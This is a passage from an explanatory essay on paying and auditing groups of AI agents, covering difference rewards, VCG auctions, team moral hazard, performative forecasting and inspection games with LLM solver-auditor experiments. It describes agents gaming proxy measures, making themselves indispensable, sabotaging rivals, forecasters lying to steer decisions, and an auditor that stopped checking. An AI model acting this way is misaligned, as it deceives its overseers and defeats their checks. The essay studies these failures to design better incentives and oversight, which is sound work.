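An agent in a group also changes what the other agents can achieve. Paying each agent for its own output ignores this effect, even if the output is measured perfectly. Suppose five of the repair agents share a server for testing their fixes. Every job slows the rest, so each is worth 12 points minus the total number of jobs. If the other four agents run two jobs each, the fifth does best by also running two, which earns it 4 points, compared with 3 for running either one or three. The server ends up with 10 jobs worth 2 points each, for a total of 20, whereas six jobs would be worth 6 points each, for a total of 36.

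The company could instead pay each agent based on the group's total, or pay it its marginal contribution, which is the group's total with the agent minus the total without it. Under the second rule, if the others run five jobs, together worth 35 points, an agent that adds one job raises the total to 36 and earns 1 point. Adding a second job would lower the total to 35 and the agent's pay to zero, so the agent stops at one.

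| What each agent earns | Jobs | Value of the jobs | Points paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of its own jobs | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| The group's whole total | 6 | 36 | 180 |
| An equal share of the total | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Its marginal contribution | 6 | 36 | 8 |

(The last row assumes that four agents run one job and the fifth runs two.)

Marginal-contribution pay works because the agent cannot affect the amount the company subtracts. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that if an agent's reward is the group's result minus an amount that depends only on what the other agents do, the agent's actions raise its reward exactly when they raise the group's result. Computer scientists call such payments difference rewards. Paying everyone the whole total is the special case in which the company subtracts nothing.

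### Tolls and auctions

Economists reached the same idea through corrective (Pigouvian) taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. An agent that runs the sixth job gets 6 points from it but takes 1 point from each of the other five jobs. Charging the agent 5 points leaves it with 1, its marginal contribution.

A flat toll of 4.8 points per job would also lead to six jobs and is simpler to run, but the company has to know the right toll in advance. If demand grew so that each job was worth 20 minus the total number of jobs, the best number would be 10 jobs, worth 100, while the old toll would lead to 13, worth 91. Marginal-contribution pay adjusts by itself, provided the company can work out what the group would have achieved without each agent.

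Sometimes the company doesn't know how much each agent would gain from the server, and has to ask. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments give agents a reason to answer truthfully. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes how each agent reports its values, the mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total, and each agent pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose three agents value a test slot at 9, 7 and 4 points, and there are two slots. The first two agents win, and each pays 4, because the third agent would have had a slot if either winner were absent. If the second agent bid 3, it would lose a slot that is worth 7 to it and costs 4. If the third bid 8, it would win, but it would pay 7 for a slot worth 4 to it. Agents can still beat the scheme by coordinating. If the third agrees to bid nothing, the other two pay nothing.

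*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reserves the name VCG for payments based on reported values and uses "Groves" or "Pigouvian" for charges on what agents actually do. The difference matters because a company that can observe the jobs directly doesn't need to ask for reports. VCG also takes more computation. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), a study of electricity markets, notes that the market operator must solve the allocation problem once with everyone and once more without each agent, or 21 times for 20 agents. The study uses VCG as a theoretical benchmark but does not propose it for setting actual payments, partly because VCG can run a deficit.

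Whether language models bid truthfully depends on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 VCG-style auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in only one of 30 trials. The second model's bids were still close enough to its true values that the right agent won every auction, but such deviations would matter more if agents' values were close together.

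Chains of auctions need further assumptions. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) examines a design in which agents buy and sell a task between steps. The proof that this produces the best workflow assumes that every agent considers only the current transaction and that the market contains an exact copy of each agent. The copies make the second-highest bid equal the highest, so the seller receives the task's full value. Real markets of different models don't contain such copies.

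### Learning from the reward

In the table, paying each agent an equal share of the total does as well as paying it for its marginal contribution. Equal shares do worse when agents have to learn from the reward or when work requires them to give something up.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the learning problem with 168 simulated agents. Each week, every agent chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, using only its own past rewards as a guide. A night was worth most to the group with six visitors and almost nothing when badly overcrowded. The researchers compared three rewards, and in a typical run the group's weekly results after 2,000 weeks were:

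| Reward | Group's result |
|---|---|
| An equal split of the night's value among its visitors | 3.25 |
| The group's whole total | 6.01 |
| Marginal contribution | 13.05 |

Splitting each night's value spread the agents evenly, with about 24 on every night, so every night was overcrowded. When rewarded for their marginal contribution, the agents found the best arrangement, with six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents rewarded with the whole total also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, over 30 times as long. The other 167 agents also affect the total, so an agent can hardly see the effect of its own choice. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that this problem gets worse as the group grows. Marginal contribution was also easy to compute here, because it depended only on attendance on the agent's own night.

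The best arrangement left most of the agents in a bar so crowded that the night was worthless. That doesn't matter for software, but people would object, and the group's total doesn't measure fairness.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) applied difference rewards to computer networks. Conventional routers send each packet by its own quickest path, ignoring the delay this causes other packets. In simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with conventional routers than with routers using difference rewards, even though the conventional routers had exact information about costs and the others had only estimates.

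The paradox in the title is that adding a link to a network can make it slower. In one of the paper's examples, six drivers travel between two towns, three on each of two roads, at a cost of 83 each. A new shortcut then joins the roads. It looks attractive to each driver, two of them end up taking it, and everyone's cost rises to 92. Charges for delay would prevent this. The first driver to use the shortcut raises the total cost from 498 to 524, and a driver who had to bear the whole increase of 26 would stay on the old road.

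#### Language models

The evidence is weaker for language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of small models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, wrote out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, used it to produce an answer. The Thinker's reward was based on its marginal contribution, which was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. In the main comparison, this method beat a shared reward on the principal test for all four models, but only by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller test, one model scored 45% with the method and 57.5% with the shared reward. With a different training algorithm, another model scored 84.4% on the principal test with the method and 87% with the shared reward. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, which may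 explain part of any gain.

Working out what would have happened without an agent takes the most computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that a developer has to either rerun the task or build a model that predicts the result. Rerunning is easier when agents work in text, because the developer can restart a saved conversation from any message. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (2026), tries alternative messages and continues each one to the end of the task. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that C3 needs more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

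Li and colleagues could not calculate the Solver's marginal contribution the same way, because removing the Solver leaves no answer. Instead, they gave the Solver a mixture of the pair's score and its solo score.

### Who pays for it

The same difficulty appears in the budget. If two agents are both needed for a result worth 100, each has a marginal contribution of 100, because the group achieves nothing if either is missing. The company therefore owes 200 for something worth 100. On the test server, by contrast, the payments were 8 for jobs worth 36. Marginal contributions tend to add up to more than the result is worth when agents need each other, and to less when they interfere with each other.

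In training, the developer can hand out 200 points as easily as 100, but the budget matters when the reward is money or something else scarce, such as computing time. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes budget balance, meaning that payments among the agents sum to zero, as a common requirement in such designs.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the 100. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that some such average is necessary because, once agents interact, each agent's contribution depends on who else is present. Here the Shapley value gives each agent 50, and the payments always add up to the result. But the agents no longer face the full effect of their choices. Suppose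 the work costs one agent 55 and the other 10. The project is worth doing, since it produces 100 at a total cost of 65, but the first agent will refuse to do the work for 50.

#### Holmström's theorem

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that no other division avoids the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof for a version in which several agents each choose how hard to work, and only the team's total output can be observed. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, and so does the burden of that effort on the agent. Under these conditions, if the agents always share out exactly what they produce, no sharing rule makes the best levels of effort an equilibrium.

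The proof starts from the best levels of effort, where an agent that slacks off enough to reduce output by 1 point saves about 1 point of effort. To deter this, the rule must cut the agent's pay by at least that much. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay. With 20 agents, total pay must fall by about 20 points when there is only 1 point less to share.

Equal shares of output can work very badly in a large team. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and effort e costs the agent e²/2. Total surplus is highest when each agent's effort is 1. In a team of 20, each agent receives a twentieth of the output and so chooses an effort of 0.05, and the team gets less than 10% of the surplus it could have had.

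The theorem doesn't apply if someone outside the team can keep part of the output. In the same example, the company could pay every agent 0.8 if the team produces the full 20, and nothing otherwise. Each agent's effort costs it 0.5, so they all prefer to work, and the company keeps 4. Holmstrom concludes that this may give firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of online notes on the theory, observes that a team can't credibly make this threat to itself, because after a near miss its members would rather renegotiate than destroy what they had made. Even with an outside owner, agents have no reason to work if most of them expect the rest to slack, and bad luck can cost everyone their pay.

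Rasmusen (1987) shows that the theorem can also fail if agents dislike risk, since the threat of a large fine on one randomly chosen member may then deter everyone. Measuring output in more ways helps too. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a balanced and efficient scheme almost always exists if the number of separate measures exceeds the total number of choices the agents make divided by one less than the number of agents. If each agent makes one choice, 20 agents need two measures, since the threshold is 20/19, and two agents need three. This result assumes that the designer knows exactly how effort affects each measure.

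A designer cannot set one agent's pay in isolation, even when the production process is known. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) points out that when a contract change leads one team member to work harder, the others' effort may become more or less productive, so they respond even though their own contracts have not changed.

### When agents can do more than the designer knows

A designer rarely knows everything that agents could do. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study what a contract can guarantee when the agents know all the available actions, but the designer knows only some of them and can't fine anyone. They find that the contract should align the agents' interests by making each agent's pay rise linearly with everyone else's. If the agents also have to share out exactly what they produce, each gets a fixed percentage of its value.

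In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and Toikka (2017) prove that any contract that fails to align agents' interests has a worst case in which the designer does no better than by paying nothing. One example is a bonus for whichever of two agents produces more. Suppose each agent has an action, unknown to the designer, that takes no effort and makes it win at the other's expense, such as sabotage or claiming credit for the other's work. If both use it, they produce nothing, but each still does best by using it. The only equilibrium therefore has no output, and the designer still pays the bonus.

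Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, extends this to agents whose work doesn't interact. The designer should link their pay if she doesn't know each agent's options, though she would have no reason to if she did. For a single agent, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find that choosing the agent's percentage at random can improve the guarantee by an arbitrarily large amount.

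Agents who share pay are still tempted to rely on others' work, so the guaranteed surplus is often small. If n agents split the value equally and doing nothing is free, Dai and Toikka's formula gives a guaranteed surplus equal to the value of the work the designer knows about, minus n times its total cost. Work worth 100 that costs two agents a total of 20 has a guaranteed surplus of 60. With 20 agents, the work would have to be worth more than 20 times its cost for the contract to guarantee any surplus. These are worst cases, and many contests work well enough in practice. But developers often discover what AI agents can do only after deploying them, so the worst case deserves more attention for AI agents.

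Marginal-contribution pay is also vulnerable to unknown actions. The agent must not be able to influence the amount the company subtracts, but it can sometimes do so by making itself indispensable. Suppose the repair pool produces 100 with a certain agent and 90 without it, so the agent earns 10. It then starts writing fixes that only it can maintain. The pool's output falls to 95, but would fall to 40 if the agent left, so the agent now earns 55. For training, Li and colleagues require that the comparison run not depend on what the removed agent did in the run being scored. A company that compares the pool's results before and after retiring an agent breaks that rule, because the agent's code is still there.

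### Aligning agents with the wrong measure

All of these payments align agents with whatever measure the company uses as the group's result. If that measure is a proxy, marginal-contribution pay makes the group better at optimising the proxy.

The repair pool's reviewers start skimming when submissions exceed 60 a day, which happens when a seventh agent switches to quick patches. Under the original scheme, which pays agents individually, the switch raises that agent's pay from 20 to 40 points. Now suppose the company pays each agent its marginal contribution to the pool's accepted fixes. Because the seventh agent's switch makes the reviewers skim, it also gets the other six agents' bad patches through. Accepted fixes rise from 34 to 54, and the seventh agent's pay rises from 20 to 220 points, even though the number of repairs that work falls from 34 to 33. The scheme that was supposed to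 improve on individual pay makes this agent's gain from switching ten times as large.

If the company could have measured working repairs, marginal-contribution pay would have worked very well. A thorough agent would have earned 20 points and a quick one 10, whatever the others did, and the bad equilibrium would have disappeared. It is therefore worth improving the measure before paying agents for their effect on it, especially since under such pay the whole group has reason to neglect anything the measure omits.

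In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood formally separate control problems from cooperation problems. In a delegation game, several people, the principals, each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents interact. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, and a cooperation problem arises when the agents work badly together. Either problem can come from differing preferences or from a lack of ability.

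Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beach road. By the cars' own objectives, the motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, less a penalty for congestion if both choose the same road. Left to themselves, both cars take the motorway:

| Choice of the two cars | Total for the cars | Total for the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 6 | 5 |
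| Only the second takes the beach road | 8 | 6 |
| Only the first takes the beach road | 8 | 10 |
| Both take the beach road | 0 | 3 |

Rewarding each car for its marginal contribution would get the cars to take different roads, which is the best they can do under their own objectives. But those objectives give them no reason to prefer the outcome worth 10 to the passengers over the one worth 6.

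Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent is competent and wants exactly what its principal wants, yet the principals lose almost everything they could have had in the only equilibrium. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are nearly identical. Their main theorem bounds the principals' total loss by a sum with separate terms for control and cooperation, and payments between agents affect only the cooperation term.

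They also tested the measures on randomly generated games, and found that principals did better on average as any of them improved. That average is weak evidence about a particular scheme with a known loophole. In the repair pool, agents that cooperated perfectly to raise the number of accepted fixes would all write quick patches, which would halve the number of working repairs. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was easier than ability to estimate from limited data, which helps a designer decide what to check first. But their estimates require a sample of how good each outcome was for the principals, which a company relying on a proxy lacks.

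### Harm to outsiders

The group's total leaves out effects on people outside the group unless the designer includes them. Suppose every job on the test server also slows the company's website, a loss of 4 points for its users. Marginal-contribution pay based on the agents' own total still leads to six jobs, for a net value of 36 − 24 = 12. An additional toll of 4 points per job reduces the number to four, which gives the highest net value, 16. Harm that comes later can also be left out. Wolpert and Tumer show that even routers that minimise the total cost of current traffic can do badly over time, because they ignore how today's choices affect later traffic.

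To set the toll, the company has to know the harm and its price. AI researchers have proposed impact penalties for cases where a designer can't list every possible harm. The designer subtracts points based on how much the agent changes its surroundings, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. This work has mostly studied single agents. With several agents, the designer also has to work out which one is responsible for a change.

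The company could penalise each repair agent for the difference its own presence makes to the strain on reviewers. When eight agents write quick patches, there are 64 submissions. Removing any one of the eight lowers the number to 59, which is few enough for careful review, so each is penalised for the whole loss of careful review. With nine agents there are 67 submissions, and removing one still leaves 62, which is too many, so none of them is penalised. The penalty therefore disappears as the problem gets worse, and if all 20 agents write quick patches, none can reduce its penalty by stopping. A penalty on each submission is cruder but avoids this gap. The company could also penalise the group for its joint impact, but this would give each agent a weaker signal.

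### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster can affect outsiders just by making a prediction. For example, a forecast of high inflation can raise inflation by changing what consumers do. Researchers call this performative prediction. The usual scoring rules reward accuracy and give a higher expected score when the outcome is more certain, so a forecaster that maximises its score has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

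*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of patients who have a 90% chance of dying in intensive care, or 20% with extra treatment. The hospital asks for a forecast under each option and then chooses. Honest forecasts would lead it to give the treatment. But the outcome is easier to predict without treatment, so the expected score on the standard logarithmic rule is higher, at about −0.33 compared with −0.50 with treatment. The forecaster therefore does better by falsely claiming that treatment would raise the risk of death above 90%. The hospital then withholds treatment, so nobody tests the false forecast, and the forecaster gets the higher score for its accurate 90% forecast. Earlier work had proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can prevent this with a single forecaster if the hospital always takes the option that looks best.

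Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. An easily predicted outcome then raises everyone's score equally and benefits nobody. The hospital must also judge each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. If one forecaster makes the false claim about the treatment, another can report the true 20%. The hospital then gives the treatment, and the honest forecaster gains at the other's expense.

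Hudson proves that the hospital picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that forecasters are honest about the option it picks. They gain nothing by lying about the other options, although their forecasts for those may not be exactly right. A further theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind work, so such honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

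Experiments in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes agreed with the theory. Models trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the chosen action, less accurate overall, and less useful to the decision-maker than models trained on zero-sum scores. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a model had already learned, and when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it removed the steering faster than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision.

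Competition therefore removes the scoring incentive to steer outcomes, at least in theory and in a toy setting. A forecaster that cares about the outcome for some other reason still has a motive to steer it. The main proofs also assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The options must also be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast can still influence which dish they order there.

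This result can be reconciled with Dai and Toikka's warning about contests. Hudson's forecasters can only report probabilities, whereas the agents in a contest may be able to sabotage each other. A forecaster that could corrupt a rival's data would have an incentive to do so. Holmstrom finds that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information, which is all the hospital wants from its forecasters.

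## Setting penalties when inspectors respond too

Many schemes also penalise agents for breaking the rules, which requires someone to detect violations. The standard account of penalties comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a person considering a crime weighs the gain (g) against the penalty (p) and the chance of detection (c). The crime is worthwhile when g is greater than c × p, so doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Since inspectors cost money and a larger fine usually doesn't, the cheapest way to deter crime on this account is to combine heavy penalties with few inspections.

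In the repair pool, suppose an agent saves effort worth 1 point by submitting a bad patch instead of a sound fix, but earns 2 points less if a reviewer catches it. (The pool's usual awards are larger, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) If reviewers test half of all submissions, the average loss from a bad patch is 1 point, which equals the effort saved, so the agent is indifferent. If the company doubles the penalty to 4 points, the average loss rises to 2, and no agent should submit a bad patch.

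Becker's calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors decide it, as Rauhut and Junker (2009) point out in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. For example, reviewers who earn points for catching bad patches have no reason to keep testing if nobody submits any.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, set out a version for AI systems, in which a solver produces answers and an auditor decides whether to check them. Let x be the share of answers that comply with the rules and y the share that the auditor checks. The payoffs depend on five numbers:

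- T, the temptation, is what the solver gains from a violation.
- D is how much less the solver earns if the auditor catches the violation.
- R is the auditor's reward for a catch.
- K is the cost of an audit.
- F is the further cost to the auditor if the answer turns out to be sound.

A violation then gains the solver T − yD on average, and an audit gains the auditor (1 − x)R − xF − K.

If D is greater than T and R is greater than K, no fixed pattern of behaviour can last. When the auditor checks everything, the solver complies, so checking stops paying. When the auditor checks nothing, the solver violates the rules, so checking pays again. The only equilibrium is mixed, which means that each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Setting both average gains to zero gives

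x = (R − K) / (R + F)  and  y = T / D

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The solver's penalty determines how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's pay determines how often the solver complies. With T, K and F all equal to 1, the results are:

| Catch reward (R) | Loss if caught (D) | Compliance | Audit rate | Violations caught | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
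| 4 | 2 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 9 | 2 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 4 | 80% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

(The last two columns are shares of all submissions.)

Doubling the penalty leaves compliance at 60% but halves the audit rate. Reviewers then catch half as many violations, which looks like a fall in cheating but happens because they miss more.

Doubling the penalty saves 25 audits per 100 submissions but lets through 10 more bad patches. If the company counts each audit as a loss of 1 point, and bad patches do no harm once a reviewer catches them, the change is worthwhile only if each missed patch does less than 2.5 points of harm.

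Raising the catch reward increases compliance, but with diminishing returns. Reaching 95% compliance takes a reward of 39 points. The company's payout hardly changes, because catches become rarer as the reward for each one grows. With D at 2, the company pays reviewers an average of 0.8 points per submission when the reward is 4, and just under 1 point when the reward is 39.

### Changing the assumptions

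The penalty has no effect on compliance in this game because the auditor's pay doesn't depend on it. If inspectors keep part of each fine, or win more credit for serious cases, a heavier penalty also gives them more reason to inspect. If R rises from 4 to 6 when D rises from 2 to 4, for example, compliance increases from 60% to 71%. Bribery can also link the two sides' payoffs, because an offender facing a heavier penalty will pay more to avoid it.

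The order of moves also matters. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version in which the inspector commits to a policy first and potential offenders respond. In that version, stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law lead to more offences.

The repair pool shows one way this can happen. Suppose a reviewer announces how often it will test, D is 2, and it loses 6 points for each bad patch it misses. If it tests slightly more than half of the submissions, no agent cheats, and the reviewer loses about 1 point per submission to audits and false alarms. If it tests slightly less than half, every agent cheats. With a catch reward of 4, the reviewer then gains 1.5 points per submission from audits and loses 3 from missed patches, a net loss of 1.5, so it prefers to deter cheating. Raising the catch reward to 9 increases the gain from audits to 4, for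 a net gain of 1, so the reviewer prefers to let everyone cheat.

#### Mistaken verdicts

The basic game also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but Agarwal and colleagues extend it to audits that may be wrong. Deterrence then depends on the chance that an audit condemns a bad answer minus the chance that it condemns a sound one. If audits condemn 90% of bad patches and 10% of sound ones, the equilibrium audit rate in the example rises from 50% to 62.5%. If they condemn 70% and 30%, even auditing every submission won't deter cheating unless D is more than 2.5.

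Errors also limit how large a reward the company can safely offer for catches. In the extended model, a reviewer collects the reward whenever a fix fails the test, even when the fix is sound. If the test catches 90% of bad fixes and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, a reward above 19 points makes testing worthwhile from the wrongly failed fixes alone. All the agents then comply, but the reviewers still test everything, so one sound fix in ten fails.

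*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) examines a similar trade-off for police officers. It builds on work by Becker and George Stigler, who described how enforcers can be motivated by penalising poor enforcement or rewarding success. In the paper's model, theft is lowest when the two are in balance. Heavier penalties for wrongful arrest can protect innocent people but lead to more crime. If those penalties are too light, however, investigations get worse, which weakens deterrence. Where officers face very little accountability, increasing it therefore reduces both crime and false convictions.

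### Laboratory tests

People respond to their own penalties more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker ran the inspection game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig, who made 5,880 decisions. After earning money in a quiz, half of them could steal from each other. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check on them and earned 10 for discovering a theft. The penalty was 6 points for 15 periods and 25 points for another 15. Some groups started with the lower penalty and others with the higher one.

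In equilibrium, people would steal half the time under either penalty, while inspections would fall from 83% to 20% under the heavier one. In the experiment, the heavier penalty significantly reduced theft, which was predicted to stay the same. It also significantly reduced inspections, but by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are only partly strategic. Their simulations of possible explanations suggest that people misjudge how others behave and choose somewhat randomly.

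*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the other half of the theory with 200 people. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced crime, as predicted. They also increased inspections, which the theory predicted would not change.

Inspectors' pay is the more dependable of the two tools because it reduced crime both in theory and in the laboratory. The effect of penalties seems to depend on limits to people's strategic reasoning. More strategic agents, possibly including capable AI systems, might behave more as the theory predicts, so heavier penalties might achieve less with them.

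#### Fines, bonuses and discretion

Rewarding compliance instead of penalising violations can, in theory, backfire. An employer who must pay a bonus whenever an inspection finds good work has less reason to inspect, so the bonus acts like an increase in F. In the repair pool, raising F from 1 to 2 lowers compliance from 60% to 50%.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses in an experiment and found that fines deterred violations. *Bankers, beware*, Nosenzo and colleagues' briefing on the research, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Only the employers benefited from fines, though, and workers earned less with fines than without them.

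Rewards did better in a later experiment that let employers decide when to use them. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) paired 178 people for at least 70 rounds, with one employer and one worker in each pair. Working cost the worker 15 points and earned the employer 40. The employer paid a wage of 20, but could spend 15 on an inspection and withhold the wage if the worker had shirked.

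In some groups, the employer could also spend up to 5 points a round on sanctions or rewards. Each point spent took 3 points from the worker or gave the worker 3. A selfish employer playing a single round would never spend these points, so the one-round equilibrium was the same for every group.

| Employer's extra powers | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 75% | 75% |
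| None | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Rewards, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

Employers who could freely give rewards inspected less than half as often as those with no extra powers, yet their workers shirked only a third as much. The gains from sanctions again went entirely to employers, while the gains from rewards were split more evenly between employers and workers.

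Sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat. When employers had to inspect before imposing a sanction, workers caught shirking shirked again in the next round 50% of the time if the employer took no action and 48% of the time after the maximum sanction.

The success of free rewards depended on two features of the experiment. Employers and workers stayed together for many rounds, so an employer had time to build a reputation for rewarding good work. Employers could also tell from their own earnings whether the worker had worked, even without inspecting. The software company can't do this if it has to test a patch to find out whether it's any good.

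### Training a solver and an auditor together

AI agents in training may keep circling the mixed equilibrium without ever settling there. Suppose compliance rises from 60% to 70%, with R at 4 and D at 2. An audit now loses 0.5 points on average, so training makes the auditor check less. Once it checks fewer than half of the answers, violating earns more points than complying, and compliance falls until audits gain points on average again. The cycle can then repeat.

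Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the agents close to a state in which the solver complies and the auditor rarely checks. That state isn't an equilibrium, but the agents learn gradually, so the designer has time to change the rewards before either agent drifts far from it. This would be harder with an agent that anticipated the changes.

They tested the idea on programming tasks with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or abstained. A separate set of tests established whether the program was correct, and each outcome had a value to the designer:

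| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1.0 |

Training lasted 80 rounds. In each one, a controller chose one of eight reward tables, based on how well each had recently served the designer, and then the solver and the auditor each trained for 75 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained two pairs with fixed rewards and one solver on its own. They then measured how often each solver submitted a wrong program on 200 tasks that they had kept out of training, with eight attempts at each:

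| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.619 |
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Fixed default table | 0.598 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |

Part of the improvement came from the solver abstaining, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every task, it failed 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks. By contrast, a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining learned to abstain 97.5% of the time.

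Most of the gain came from training the solver. The designer earned an average of 0.176 with a trained solver and an untrained auditor, 0.085 with an untrained solver and a trained auditor, and −0.053 with both untrained.

The results were worse on 400 new tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The solver trained with adaptive rewards still submitted fewer wrong programs than the solver trained on rewards of 0 or 1 (57% of the total compared with 84%). But it abstained so often that it also solved fewer tasks, and the designer's score was lower than with the untrained model.

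Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver's balance between answering and abstaining no longer suited the new tasks. The values the designer assigned to each outcome may also be partly responsible. A caught error is worth 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1, so a wrong program is worth more on average than an abstention whenever the auditor catches over 73% of errors, and a designer who wanted a cautious solver would not choose those values.

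#### The auditor that stopped checking

With the fixed default table, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time when the researchers examined it midway through training. They attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left fewer errors to find, as in the inspection game.

However, about 60% of this solver's attempts on the held-out tasks were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor had plenty to catch. The reward table was probably a larger factor. The auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to check a wrong program. The solver then had no reason to abstain, because an uncaught wrong program earned it 0.1, the same as abstaining.

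It is unclear how much the adaptive choice of rewards contributed. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, which is close to what random choice would produce, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. None of the comparison runs switched tables at random, so random switching might have helped as much. Two of the eight tables penalised the auditor for staying silent about a wrong program, and using one of those throughout might have been enough to keep it checking.

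How often the tables change also seems to matter. In a further run, switching half as often, with twice as much training between switches, worked better. Frequent switching gives the agents less time to adapt to each table, which makes the table's effect harder to judge.

### Committing to an audit rate

Penalties work as Becker described if the designer can commit to an audit rate even when the auditors would gain by changing it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study the best policy for a designer who can commit this way. They assume that when several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one worst for the designer.

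In one of their examples, which could describe a benefits office, half of the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming the larger amount pays a penalty of 4, and each audit costs the office 1. A false claim gains a claimant 1 and risks losing 4, so the office needs to audit more than a quarter of the larger claims to deter false ones. Just above that rate, the office's average net benefit per claimant is close to 1.88. At exactly a quarter, claimants are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium all of them claim the larger amount, which reduces the benefit to 0.25. So there is no exact best rate, and the office should audit somewhat more than a quarter of the larger claims.

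Das and colleagues prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never hurt a committed designer. If the penalty in the example doubles to 8, the office can halve its audit rate to just over an eighth and everyone still claims honestly. When the penalty doubles in the inspection game, the audit rate also halves, but 40% of submissions are still violations.

Commitment is harder when the office can run only a limited number of audits. Suppose there are 100 claimants and the penalty is 4. If only the 50 people entitled to the larger payment claim it, about 13 audits are enough to deter the rest. But if all 100 claim it, 25 audits cover only a quarter of the claims, which isn't enough. To rule out this second equilibrium, the office needs capacity for more than 25 audits, about twice what it will use when people are honest. Reviewers in the repair pool have the same problem when they get more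 submissions than they can check carefully.

The office could also vary its audit rate according to the claims it receives. Das and colleagues find that this doesn't help when the office pays for each audit, has no fixed limit on audits, and sets penalties that don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Their results assume that audits always detect false claims and that the auditors carry out the policy. In practice, the designer may be tempted to abandon the policy once everyone complies, because the audits then find nothing and look wasteful.

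#### Random review

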